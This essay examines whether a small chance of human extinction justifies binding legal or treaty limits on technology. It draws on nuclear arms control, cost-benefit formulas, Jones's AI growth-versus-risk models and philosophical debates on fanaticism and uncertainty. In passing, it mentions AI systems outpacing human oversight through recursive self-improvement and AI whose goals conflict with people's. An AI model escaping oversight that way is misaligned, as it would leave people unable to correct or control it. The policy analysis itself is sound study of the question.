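# Does a Small Chance of Human Extinction Justify Binding Limits on a Technology?

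## The question and the terms it turns on

Some technologies could bring large benefits but also carry some chance of ending the human species. Binding limits on a technology are limits that a law or treaty obliges people to keep. Whether a small chance of extinction justifies them is a question of ethics, law and international politics. Today people ask it mostly about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The precedent they cite most often is nuclear arms control, a body of treaties that the United States, the Soviet Union and other states began to build in the 1960s.

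Suppose a technology would cure many diseases and raise incomes nearly everywhere, but well-informed people put the chance that it kills everyone at about one in a hundred. Suppose too that most of the danger comes from one part of it, such as the most powerful versions, so banning that part would preserve many of the benefits. May a government ban the dangerous part? May a group of governments ban it by treaty and pressure countries that would rather continue developing it?

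### Worth, authority and workability

An answer has to address three separate questions. The first is whether the danger justifies the limit's drawbacks, chiefly that some benefits would arrive late or never. The second is whether anyone may impose the limit on people who don't accept it. The third is whether the limit, once adopted, would hold and reduce the danger.

People often confuse these. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for AI legislation that called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Someone could think a pause infeasible because it wouldn't work without thinking it undesirable, or the reverse. His reasons also address different questions. His fear that authoritarian states would build AI first concerns what a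 pause would achieve if rivals ignored it, the "great benefits" of AI concern what a pause would give up, and his belief that companies can build AI safely concerns how large the danger is.

People can agree that the danger is worth great sacrifices to avoid and still question whether a limit is workable, because a limit may not reduce the danger. Suppose a law stops one careful country from developing the technology while a careless one continues. The chance of extinction might stay at one in a hundred, or rise to one in fifty because the careless country now develops it first. A limit's risk reduction is the fall in the probability of extinction after subtracting any new risk that the limit creates. In this example it is zero or negative, yet the limit still requires the same sacrifices. So calling a one-in-a-hundred danger intolerable doesn't show whether any particular law would reduce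 it.

Authority is a separate problem. A legislature can bind firms on its own territory, but a technology that could kill everyone also endangers foreigners who had no vote, and a ban that powerful states press on others deprives them of benefits they never agreed to give up. Treaties ease this problem by binding only the states that join, but they don't remove it. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other party promises not to make or acquire such weapons (the text is in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). A government can regard nuclear war as a horror and still reject that division, as India, which never joined, has done for decades.

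Conversely, a particular rule for licensing medicines or aircraft can do more harm than good, even though hardly anyone doubts that a state may license them.

### Extinction, and how small is small

Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. Writers often use it interchangeably with two broader terms. *Existential risk* is an older term used by philosophers. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, covers an outcome that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent worldwide tyranny might count, even though people would survive under it. *Global catastrophic risk* is a looser term. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, notes that it has no single crisp definition and generally refers to serious damage to human well-being on a global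 scale. A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would leave four billion people alive.

The distinction matters for the nuclear precedent. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls that President Kennedy warned the United Nations of a day when the planet "may no longer be habitable". The treaty drafters used less absolute language. The NPT's preamble opens with "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". The negotiators of the 1963 test ban wrote of ending the arms race and the radioactive contamination of the environment (NTI, *Partial Test Ban Treaty*). So governments accepted binding limits without first settling whether a nuclear war would kill everyone.

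"Small but non-negligible" covers probabilities from roughly one in ten thousand to one in ten. Philosophers also discuss much smaller probabilities, such as one in many trillions, to test whether large enough stakes can make any probability matter. A person can disregard those and still take a one-in-a-hundred chance seriously.

Any such figure needs a time period. A one-in-a-hundred chance every year is a much greater danger than a one-in-a-hundred chance over a century. If the yearly chance is constant, the probability of at least one disaster in a hundred years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A yearly chance of one in ten thousand, at the bottom of the range, comes to just under one in a hundred over a century.

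### Binding and voluntary restraint

A binding restraint is a limit that a law or treaty requires its subjects to keep, with a consequence for breach. A voluntary pledge is a limit that whoever made it may drop. The two can have the same content. New START, the last treaty to cap US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the central limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The ceiling on warheads is unchanged, but neither government now has a duty to respect it.

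Breaking a binding limit in domestic law can carry severe penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law prohibiting superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the government could break up a company that violated the law, and executives could spend decades in prison. By contrast, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed shared industry limits on how far AI may surpass people and declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. A company that later abandoned that commitment would not be breaking any law.

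The contrast is less sharp between states. The 1963 test ban contains no penalty clause and no inspections, and its Article IV lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Often the only consequence of breaching a treaty is that the other side withdraws. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, describes one such case. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of developing and testing a missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty forbade. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States formally withdrew in August 2019. "Binding" therefore means something weaker in a treaty than in a criminal code, and arguments that equate the two overstate what a treaty on AI would secure.

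States also mostly keep some rules that do not bind them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 has never entered into force, yet CTBTO (2026), a factsheet from the body preparing to run the treaty, lists North Korea as the only country to have tested nuclear weapons this century. President Trump disputes that record and has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

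### Building, testing, spreading, using

A law or treaty can forbid people to build a technology, test it, spread it to others, or use it. Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, and Article II forbids the other parties to make them. The US-Soviet agreements capped how many weapons each side could hold or deploy. The test bans let states keep existing weapons, but they indirectly slow the building of new ones because, as the CTBTO points out, testing is a key step in developing them.

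States have mostly addressed the use of nuclear weapons in war through declarations. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their joint statement laid out no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

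The same four points exist for AI. Building means training a model, spreading means releasing copies of it or selling the hardware that runs it, and using means running it on real tasks. The two cases differ on testing. Arms controllers want to forbid nuclear tests, whereas Amodei wants the law to require tests of advanced AI for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes. They differ because a nuclear test helps a state build a better weapon, while a safety test of a model is supposed to show whether it should be released.

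### The nuclear background

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power both rely on fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Reactor operators keep this chain reaction steady, with each fission causing one more on average, and use the heat to generate electricity. In a bomb, the reaction multiplies until it blows the device apart, in about a millionth of a second. Fissile materials are those that can sustain such a chain reaction, and the important ones are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

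A reactor programme and a bomb programme need the same materials and largely the same plants. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to around one atom in 25, while weapons material is typically about nine in ten. An enrichment plant that starts with 140 atoms has to remove 115 atoms of uranium-238 to make reactor fuel. Removing about 24 more produces weapons material, and the same kind of machine can do it. A reactor also turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium as it runs, and a chemical plant can extract the plutonium from used fuel to make either new fuel or a weapon.

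Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that its materials, knowledge or products can serve both beneficial and destructive ends. The NPT allows peaceful use but monitors it. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, while Article III places the fissionable material in the peaceful programmes of non-nuclear-weapon states under safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that none of it goes to weapons. The overlap between peaceful and military uses also shaped the 1996 test ban treaty, which takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that negotiators chose these states because they were members of the Conference on Disarmament and had power or research reactors.

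The table gives the main agreements and their standing in December 2026.

| Agreement | What it forbids | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground ones whose debris crosses a border | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | For nuclear-weapon states, handing weapons to anyone or helping other states get them; for all other parties, making or acquiring them | In force, with no end date since 1995 |
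| US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, 1972 onward | Missiles, launchers, deployed warheads or missile defences above agreed numbers; under the INF Treaty, all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | No binding limit on long-range forces since New START expired |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions, everywhere | Not in force: 179 states have ratified, but nine of the required 44 have not |

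### Why people now ask it of AI

Comparisons between AI and nuclear danger became common in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects that the comparison with a sudden nuclear war is misleading and that the slow, cascading disruption of a nuclear winter would be a better model. The warnings have since grown more specific. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, in Common Dreams, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose Nobel Prize-winning work underlies modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Even the low end of that range is at the upper limit of what counts as "small". Companies are also moving toward recursive self-improvement, in which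 AI systems develop their own successors, and many fear that human oversight could not keep up. The benefits are on a similar scale to the risks. Kluth observes that the main benefit of nuclear technology was electricity, while superintelligence might cure diseases. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that by September 2026 lawmakers in both the United States and the United Kingdom had bills to ban superintelligent AI. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January.

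People take four main positions on this question. Some supporters of limits reason from expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. They hold that extinction is so large a loss that even a small chance of it outweighs the drawbacks of a limit. Others think it is reason enough for restraint that nobody knows the probability, or that nobody may expose the whole world to such a danger without its consent. Opponents of binding limits reply that the limits would sacrifice real benefits and concentrate power, perhaps without making anyone safer. A fourth group accepts binding limits but wants developers to be allowed to proceed once they have shown that a system is safe. This is roughly Amodei's view. Campaigners such as Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, disagree with him and want superintelligence outlawed now.

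## The case from expected loss

Supporters of limits who reason from expected loss treat extinction as a regulator treats any other hazard. They multiply the reduction in the probability of extinction by the value of what people would lose, then compare the result with the limit's cost. The comparison can favor or oppose a limit, and it depends heavily on which costs are counted.

### The break-even condition

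Let p be the probability of extinction if nobody imposes the limit, e the share of that probability which the limit removes, and q any new risk that the limit creates. The risk reduction is then p·e − q. Let N be the number of people counted, V the money value of preventing one death, and C everything people give up because of the limit, including lost output and cures that arrive late. The limit is worth having when

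p·e − q > C / (N·V)

V is what economists call the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the worth of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation sets V at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. American agencies infer such values mainly from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs.

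If we count only the 340 million Americans now alive, N·V is $4,828 trillion. A limit that costs $3 trillion over ten years, or roughly 1 percent of national output each year, then pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.062 percentage points (1 in 1,600). With p at 1 percent, e at 10 percent and no new risk, the limit lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $4.8 trillion, which is more than the limit costs. The limit fails the test if the new risk, q, exceeds about 0.038 percentage points, which could happen if, for example, a less careful country took the lead.

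The result depends heavily on how small the chance of extinction is. At one in ten thousand, removing the danger completely would be worth only $483 billion, so the $3 trillion limit would waste money. At one in ten, removing a tenth of the danger would be worth $48 trillion. Timing and the discount rate also matter. If the whole cost fell at the start of the decade and the whole benefit at the end, discounting at 3 percent a year would reduce the $4.8 trillion benefit to $3.6 trillion, which is still more than the limit would cost, but discounting at 7 percent would reduce it to $2.5 trillion, which is less.

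V is reliable only for small changes in risk. Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013), in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, warned the Department of Transportation's analysts against applying a constant value to substantially larger risks. At a risk of one in ten, for example, the formula implies that each person would pay $1.42 million to avoid it, which is more than most people own. It also implies that people would accept certain death for $14.2 million, which hardly anyone would do. The formula uses one number for both what people would pay to escape a large risk and what they would demand to accept it, but those sums are very different.

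### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can reason this way without accepting longtermism, the view that the welfare of far-future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to derive a 17 percent chance that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will kill at least 5 billion people this century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the danger is constant. At that rate, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

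They then estimate that a programme including vaccine development, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Using $7 million per life, the lowest official value at the time, and a 7 percent discount rate, they value the benefit at $646 billion or more. About four-fifths of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

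The weak point in the calculation is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a modest judgement, but nobody has measured the reduction. Their programme also consists mostly of spending, whereas a binding limit is a prohibition. A government can read the cost of a vaccine programme off a budget, but the loss from a ban is mainly the value of a technology that people never get to use. Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of new technology among the burdens that voters would reject if the reductions in risk were minuscule. Their calculation therefore supports the method, as well as limits whose burden is small relative to the danger they remove.

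### Catastrophe in the regulator's ledger

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had already taken this approach in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which covered asteroids, bioterrorism, climate change and accidents in particle physics. He put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure, and argued that a loss that large could justify substantial spending to prevent even very unlikely disasters. He also worked out the probability implied by a government's spending, by dividing what it spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. Even if the United States had paid all of it, that amount would make sense as a full response only if it lowered the risk by no more than about 1 in 48 million. Few officials would defend that number, but they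 haven't chosen it either. Spending can be low because nobody did the calculation, or because each country hopes that another will pay.

US agencies routinely do such calculations for ordinary hazards when they weigh the costs and benefits of major rules under Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for regulators. But Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found no public regulatory assessment that valued pandemic mitigation or the regulation of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of people. He also notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. For a loss of $4,828 trillion, treating a one-in-ten-thousand risk as zero means ignoring an expected loss of $483 billion.

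Phillips-Robins wanted the circular to tell agencies to estimate catastrophic risks in numbers and to justify their decisions in words as well, because a calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss is fragile. The budget office rewrote the circular in 2023, with a lower discount rate of 2 percent, but an executive order of January 2025 required it to reinstate the 2003 version, which uses 3 and 7 percent. As the worked example shows, the choice of rate alone can change whether the analysis supports a limit. These rules bind agencies but not Congress, which could ban a technology without such an analysis.

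In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin weigh costs and benefits without arriving at a formula. They say that neither the benefits nor the harms of AI can be known with certainty yet. They conclude that governments should take a precautionary approach and regulate the technology itself, including its development, as well as particular uses.

### When the worst cases dominate

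The formula uses a single p, so when people are unsure what p is, expected-loss reasoning averages the possible values, weighted by confidence in each. Someone who is 90 percent confident that the danger is one in ten thousand, and 10 percent confident that it is one in ten, should use about one in a hundred. Almost all of that average comes from the pessimistic possibility, so being fairly sure that a technology is safe isn't enough to make its expected loss small.

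The economist Martin Weitzman took this much further in a 2009 paper on climate change. His "dismal theorem" concerns fat-tailed probability distributions, in which outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. Suppose each further step in severity is half as likely as the last but three times as bad. Each step then adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total has no upper limit. Weitzman argued that limited data leave us with fat tails for the climate because we can't learn from experience how bad unprecedented cases are. He combined this with a standard assumption about welfare, that the harm from each further loss of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected benefit of shifting a little consumption to the future then becomes infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

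The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and the harm grows fast enough. He objected especially to its assumption about welfare near zero consumption, which implies that a society should give up nearly everything to avoid the tiniest chance of ruin, though people don't behave that way about asteroids. He added that societies can cut the tail short by learning and changing course before they reach the worst outcomes.

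For extinction, Nordhaus has the stronger argument as long as the sum covers only living people. The loss is then enormous but can't exceed N·V, and Weitzman knew that a cap of this kind would make the expected loss finite. But the answer then depends on the size of the cap, and so on how great a loss one thinks the end of humanity would be. The point about learning applies less well to extinction than to warming, because nobody can correct course afterwards and a fast-moving disaster might give little warning.

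### What the growth would be worth

The worked example assumed a cost of $3 trillion, but a strict limit could cost far more if AI is as useful as its developers hope. Suppose that AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and that a limit kept it at 2 percent for a decade. Americans, whose annual output starts at about $29 trillion, would forgo roughly $184 trillion over the ten years. The break-even risk reduction would rise from 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 26, so even eliminating a 1 in 100 risk couldn't justify that limit.

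This overstates the case against the limit because it counts every extra dollar as equally valuable. Rich people gain less from another dollar than poor people do, but all of them lose everything if they die. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built this into a model of how large an extinction risk people should accept in exchange for rapid growth. The model appears in his working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which became a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The figures here come from the working paper.

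His key quantity is the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, while with γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. When γ is 2 or higher, welfare has an upper limit, however much a person consumes.

In the simplest version, AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction for every year that people use it. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (the 10 percent growth divided by the 1 percent risk). Jones puts the value of a year of life today at six times a year's consumption. With γ = 1, this ratio rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has multiplied by 55 and the accumulated chance of extinction is one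 in three. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated chance is 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, they shouldn't start at all, whatever the value of γ.

A fuller version treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when people adopt the technology. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

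| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more than wealth does, because years gained from cures are the same kind of thing as years lost to extinction. Every figure in the table is above 1 percent, so someone who accepts these assumptions and must choose between AI now and AI never should take the gamble at that risk. At Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, they should refuse it if γ is 2 or more and AI brings only wealth, but accept it if AI also halves the death rate.

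Laws can also delay a technology, which changes the expected loss. An extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety, and the possibility of growth from sources other than AI. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk. But if AI would halve the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, each year of delay would mean the avoidable deaths of about one person in 200. Two years of delay would mean as many expected deaths as a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction. Many of those who died would be old, so the loss in years of life is smaller, and the halved death rate is Jones's supposition, not a forecast. Still, anyone who defends a long pause by counting living people's lives has to count these deaths too.

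In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also considers how much to spend on making AI safer once people have decided to build it. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. His baseline assumes a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years, half of which money could remove. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, he calculates that the best policy is spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

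These percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. He values eliminating all the removable risk, half a percentage point, at 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to measure the value of a life in single years of consumption but the spending in ten-year blocks. When both are measured in the same units, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is nothing. The rough estimate at the start of Jones's paper is easier to defend. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 a person, or 5 to 10 percent of income a year over 10 to 20 years, if the spending removes the danger entirely. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what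 the right number was.

### Counting the people who might live later

Many philosophers think extinction is worse than the very large number of deaths counted in the sums so far. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for a billion more, so killing the last 1 percent of people could prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

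Surveys suggest that whether people see extinction as uniquely bad depends on what they have in mind. Shulman and Thornley cite a study in which 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when respondents were told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

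Nick Bostrom quantified Parfit's idea in 2013. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be about 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord agrees that the size of the future matters but adds reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on this calculation. He argues that earlier generations passed on a project that the living have no right to squander, and that humanity may be the only part of the universe capable of moral thought.

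Counting Bostrom's 10^16 lives at $14.2 million each lowers the break-even point for a $3 trillion limit from 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 47 billion. Almost any cost then becomes acceptable. Shulman and Thornley say this overshoots, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, a policy no democratic government could sustain. They would instead measure concern for the future by what citizens say they would pay for it. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, enough for extensive refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

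Counting future people also makes the new risks that a limit creates far more important. As N grows, C / (N·V) shrinks towards zero, and the case for the limit comes to depend only on whether p·e is larger than q. A longtermist who is unsure whether a ban would reduce the danger or hand the technology to someone more reckless can't settle the question by appealing to the size of the future, because it multiplies both possibilities equally. Concern for the future also doesn't always favour caution over growth. When Jones discounted the future less, the highest acceptable risk fell to between 1 and 3 percent in the case of infinite consumption with γ of 2 or 3. When he assumed that AI would also halve the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rose above 90 percent, because longer lives make the future population much larger.

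### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough stake can make any probability matter, a person who maximises expected value is open to exploitation. In Bostrom's 2009 example, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to return the next day with a fantastic reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep this promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such reasoning fanaticism.

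Bradley Monton (2019) would avoid fanaticism by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, and he suggests a personal threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. But thresholds have awkward results, because the probability that an action makes a difference can fall below the threshold when the action is considered alone and above it when the action is considered together with many others like it. Hayden Wilkinson (2022) defends fanaticism by arguing that the alternatives are worse. People who reject it, in his view, must either let minute differences in probability decide their choices or let those choices depend on distant events that they can't affect.

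Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every view about small chances of vast gains has an uncomfortable consequence. Imagine someone who is certain to live one more year. They can trade this for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then trade again for a very slightly smaller chance of a hundred, and so on. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person has given up a guaranteed year and will almost certainly get nothing. Someone who rejects this result must either refuse one of the trades, turning down a vast gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

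None of this is a reason to ignore a one-in-a-hundred danger. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, who set an unusually high threshold, was willing to ignore only chances below about one in 10,000. The break-even probability of 1 in 1,600 is also comparable to everyday risks. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, so an American's chance of dying that way over a decade is about 1 in 800, and nobody thinks it fanatical to require seat belts. However, the relevant probability is how much the limit reduces the danger, which can be much smaller than the danger itself. A minor rule in one country might change the odds by one in a billion. Defending such a rule by appeal to 10^16 future lives does run into the problem of the mugger. Counting only people now alive avoids that problem, but would justify spending no more than about $4.8 million on the rule.

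### If the danger continues

David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) makes a different objection to the astronomical figures. Thorstad argues that if extinction is likely this century and the danger continues afterward, preventing it now can be less valuable, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway. People who believe that extinction is likely this century usually think that preventing it is especially valuable.

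In his basic model, the chance of extinction, r, is the same in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r, counting that century and the ones likely to follow. A policy that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f·r. Its value is therefore f·r × v/r = f·v, which does not depend on r. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of one century, whether r is 1 percent or 20 percent. Removing one percentage point is worth a whole century if r is 1 percent, but only a twentieth of a century if r is 20 percent.

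Longtermists usually answer that the present is an unusually dangerous period, a "time of perils", and that the risk of extinction will become very low once humanity gets through it. If so, the expected loss from extinction again includes the value of a long future. Thorstad replies that the risk would have to fall soon and very steeply, and that longtermists haven't given good reason to expect this.

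His objection barely affects the argument from living people, because they mostly have decades left to live rather than millennia. Jones notes that other extinction risks enter his model through the discount rate and have little effect if they are small. Even if Shulman and Thornley's risk of 1.85 percent per decade continued indefinitely, someone who expects to live 40 more years would lose only about 4 percent of them on average, and V would fall by about as much.

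How long a limit lasts also matters in Thorstad's model. At a constant 20 percent risk per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Cutting that risk by a tenth in this century alone adds ten years, while cutting it by a tenth in every century, to 18 percent, adds more than 50 years. If governments keep a treaty for generations, it is therefore worth several times as much as a pause with the same immediate effect.

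## The case from unknown probabilities and from consent

The expected-loss case starts from a probability of extinction, which may be little more than a guess for a technology that nobody has built yet. Some supporters of limits think governments don't need that probability, because it's enough to know that a disaster is possible and irreversible. Others argue that nobody may expose other people to a risk of death without their consent, a moral claim that would hold even if everyone agreed on the probability.

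### Paying to keep a choice open

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who later oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, proposed two principles in a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay for the option of preventing it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special care against the worst case. He argued for this extra care partly because people often fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a huge disaster is, and because politicians tend to postpone precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future.

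A small example shows why keeping an option open can be worth giving up some benefits. Suppose a technology would yield benefits worth 20 in each of two periods if it is safe. If it is unsafe, deploying it brings no benefits and causes a disaster worth −1,000. Deployment is irreversible. If the government waits one period, researchers will find out for certain whether the technology is safe, and the government will allow it only if it is. Waiting gives up the first period's 20. The table shows the expected value of each policy.

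| Chance that the technology is unsafe | Deploy now | Wait, then decide | Never deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.6 | 19.8 | 0 |
| 3% | 8.8 | 19.4 | 0 |
| 5% | −12 | 19 | 0 |

If the chance of danger is 3 percent, deploying now is worth 8.8 and never deploying is worth nothing, so someone who compared only those two options would deploy. But waiting is worth 10.6 more than deploying now. Waiting is the best policy whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 2 percent, so the government needs only a rough idea of whether the chance is above or below that.

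All of this depends on what people learn while they wait. If the tests would miss half of the dangerous cases, waiting at 3 percent is worth only 4.4, and deploying at once is better. If nobody learns how to test or control AI during a pause, the pause only delays the same risk.

Opponents of regulation can use the same reasoning. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who wants governments to postpone rules on AI's existential risk until regulators know more. The option argument favours delaying whichever step is harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a law, even if slowly, but a developer can't recall the copies of a published model.

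### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who follows maximin picks B without needing to know the odds. But if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, A might well be the better choice.

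Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it "a terrible idea" as a general rule for regulators, because it would probably make people worse off. In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. A regulator who followed maximin would ban it to avoid losing the $10 million. But Sunstein finds the rule attractive under any of four conditions:

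- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating them may still pass a cost-benefit test.
- The probability distribution has a fat tail, so very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.
- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty, which means that they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

Ordinary expected-loss reasoning already covers cases where eliminating the danger passes a cost-benefit test, and fat tails raise the problem Weitzman found in climate economics. Only the argument from Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, can support limits without relying on a probability.

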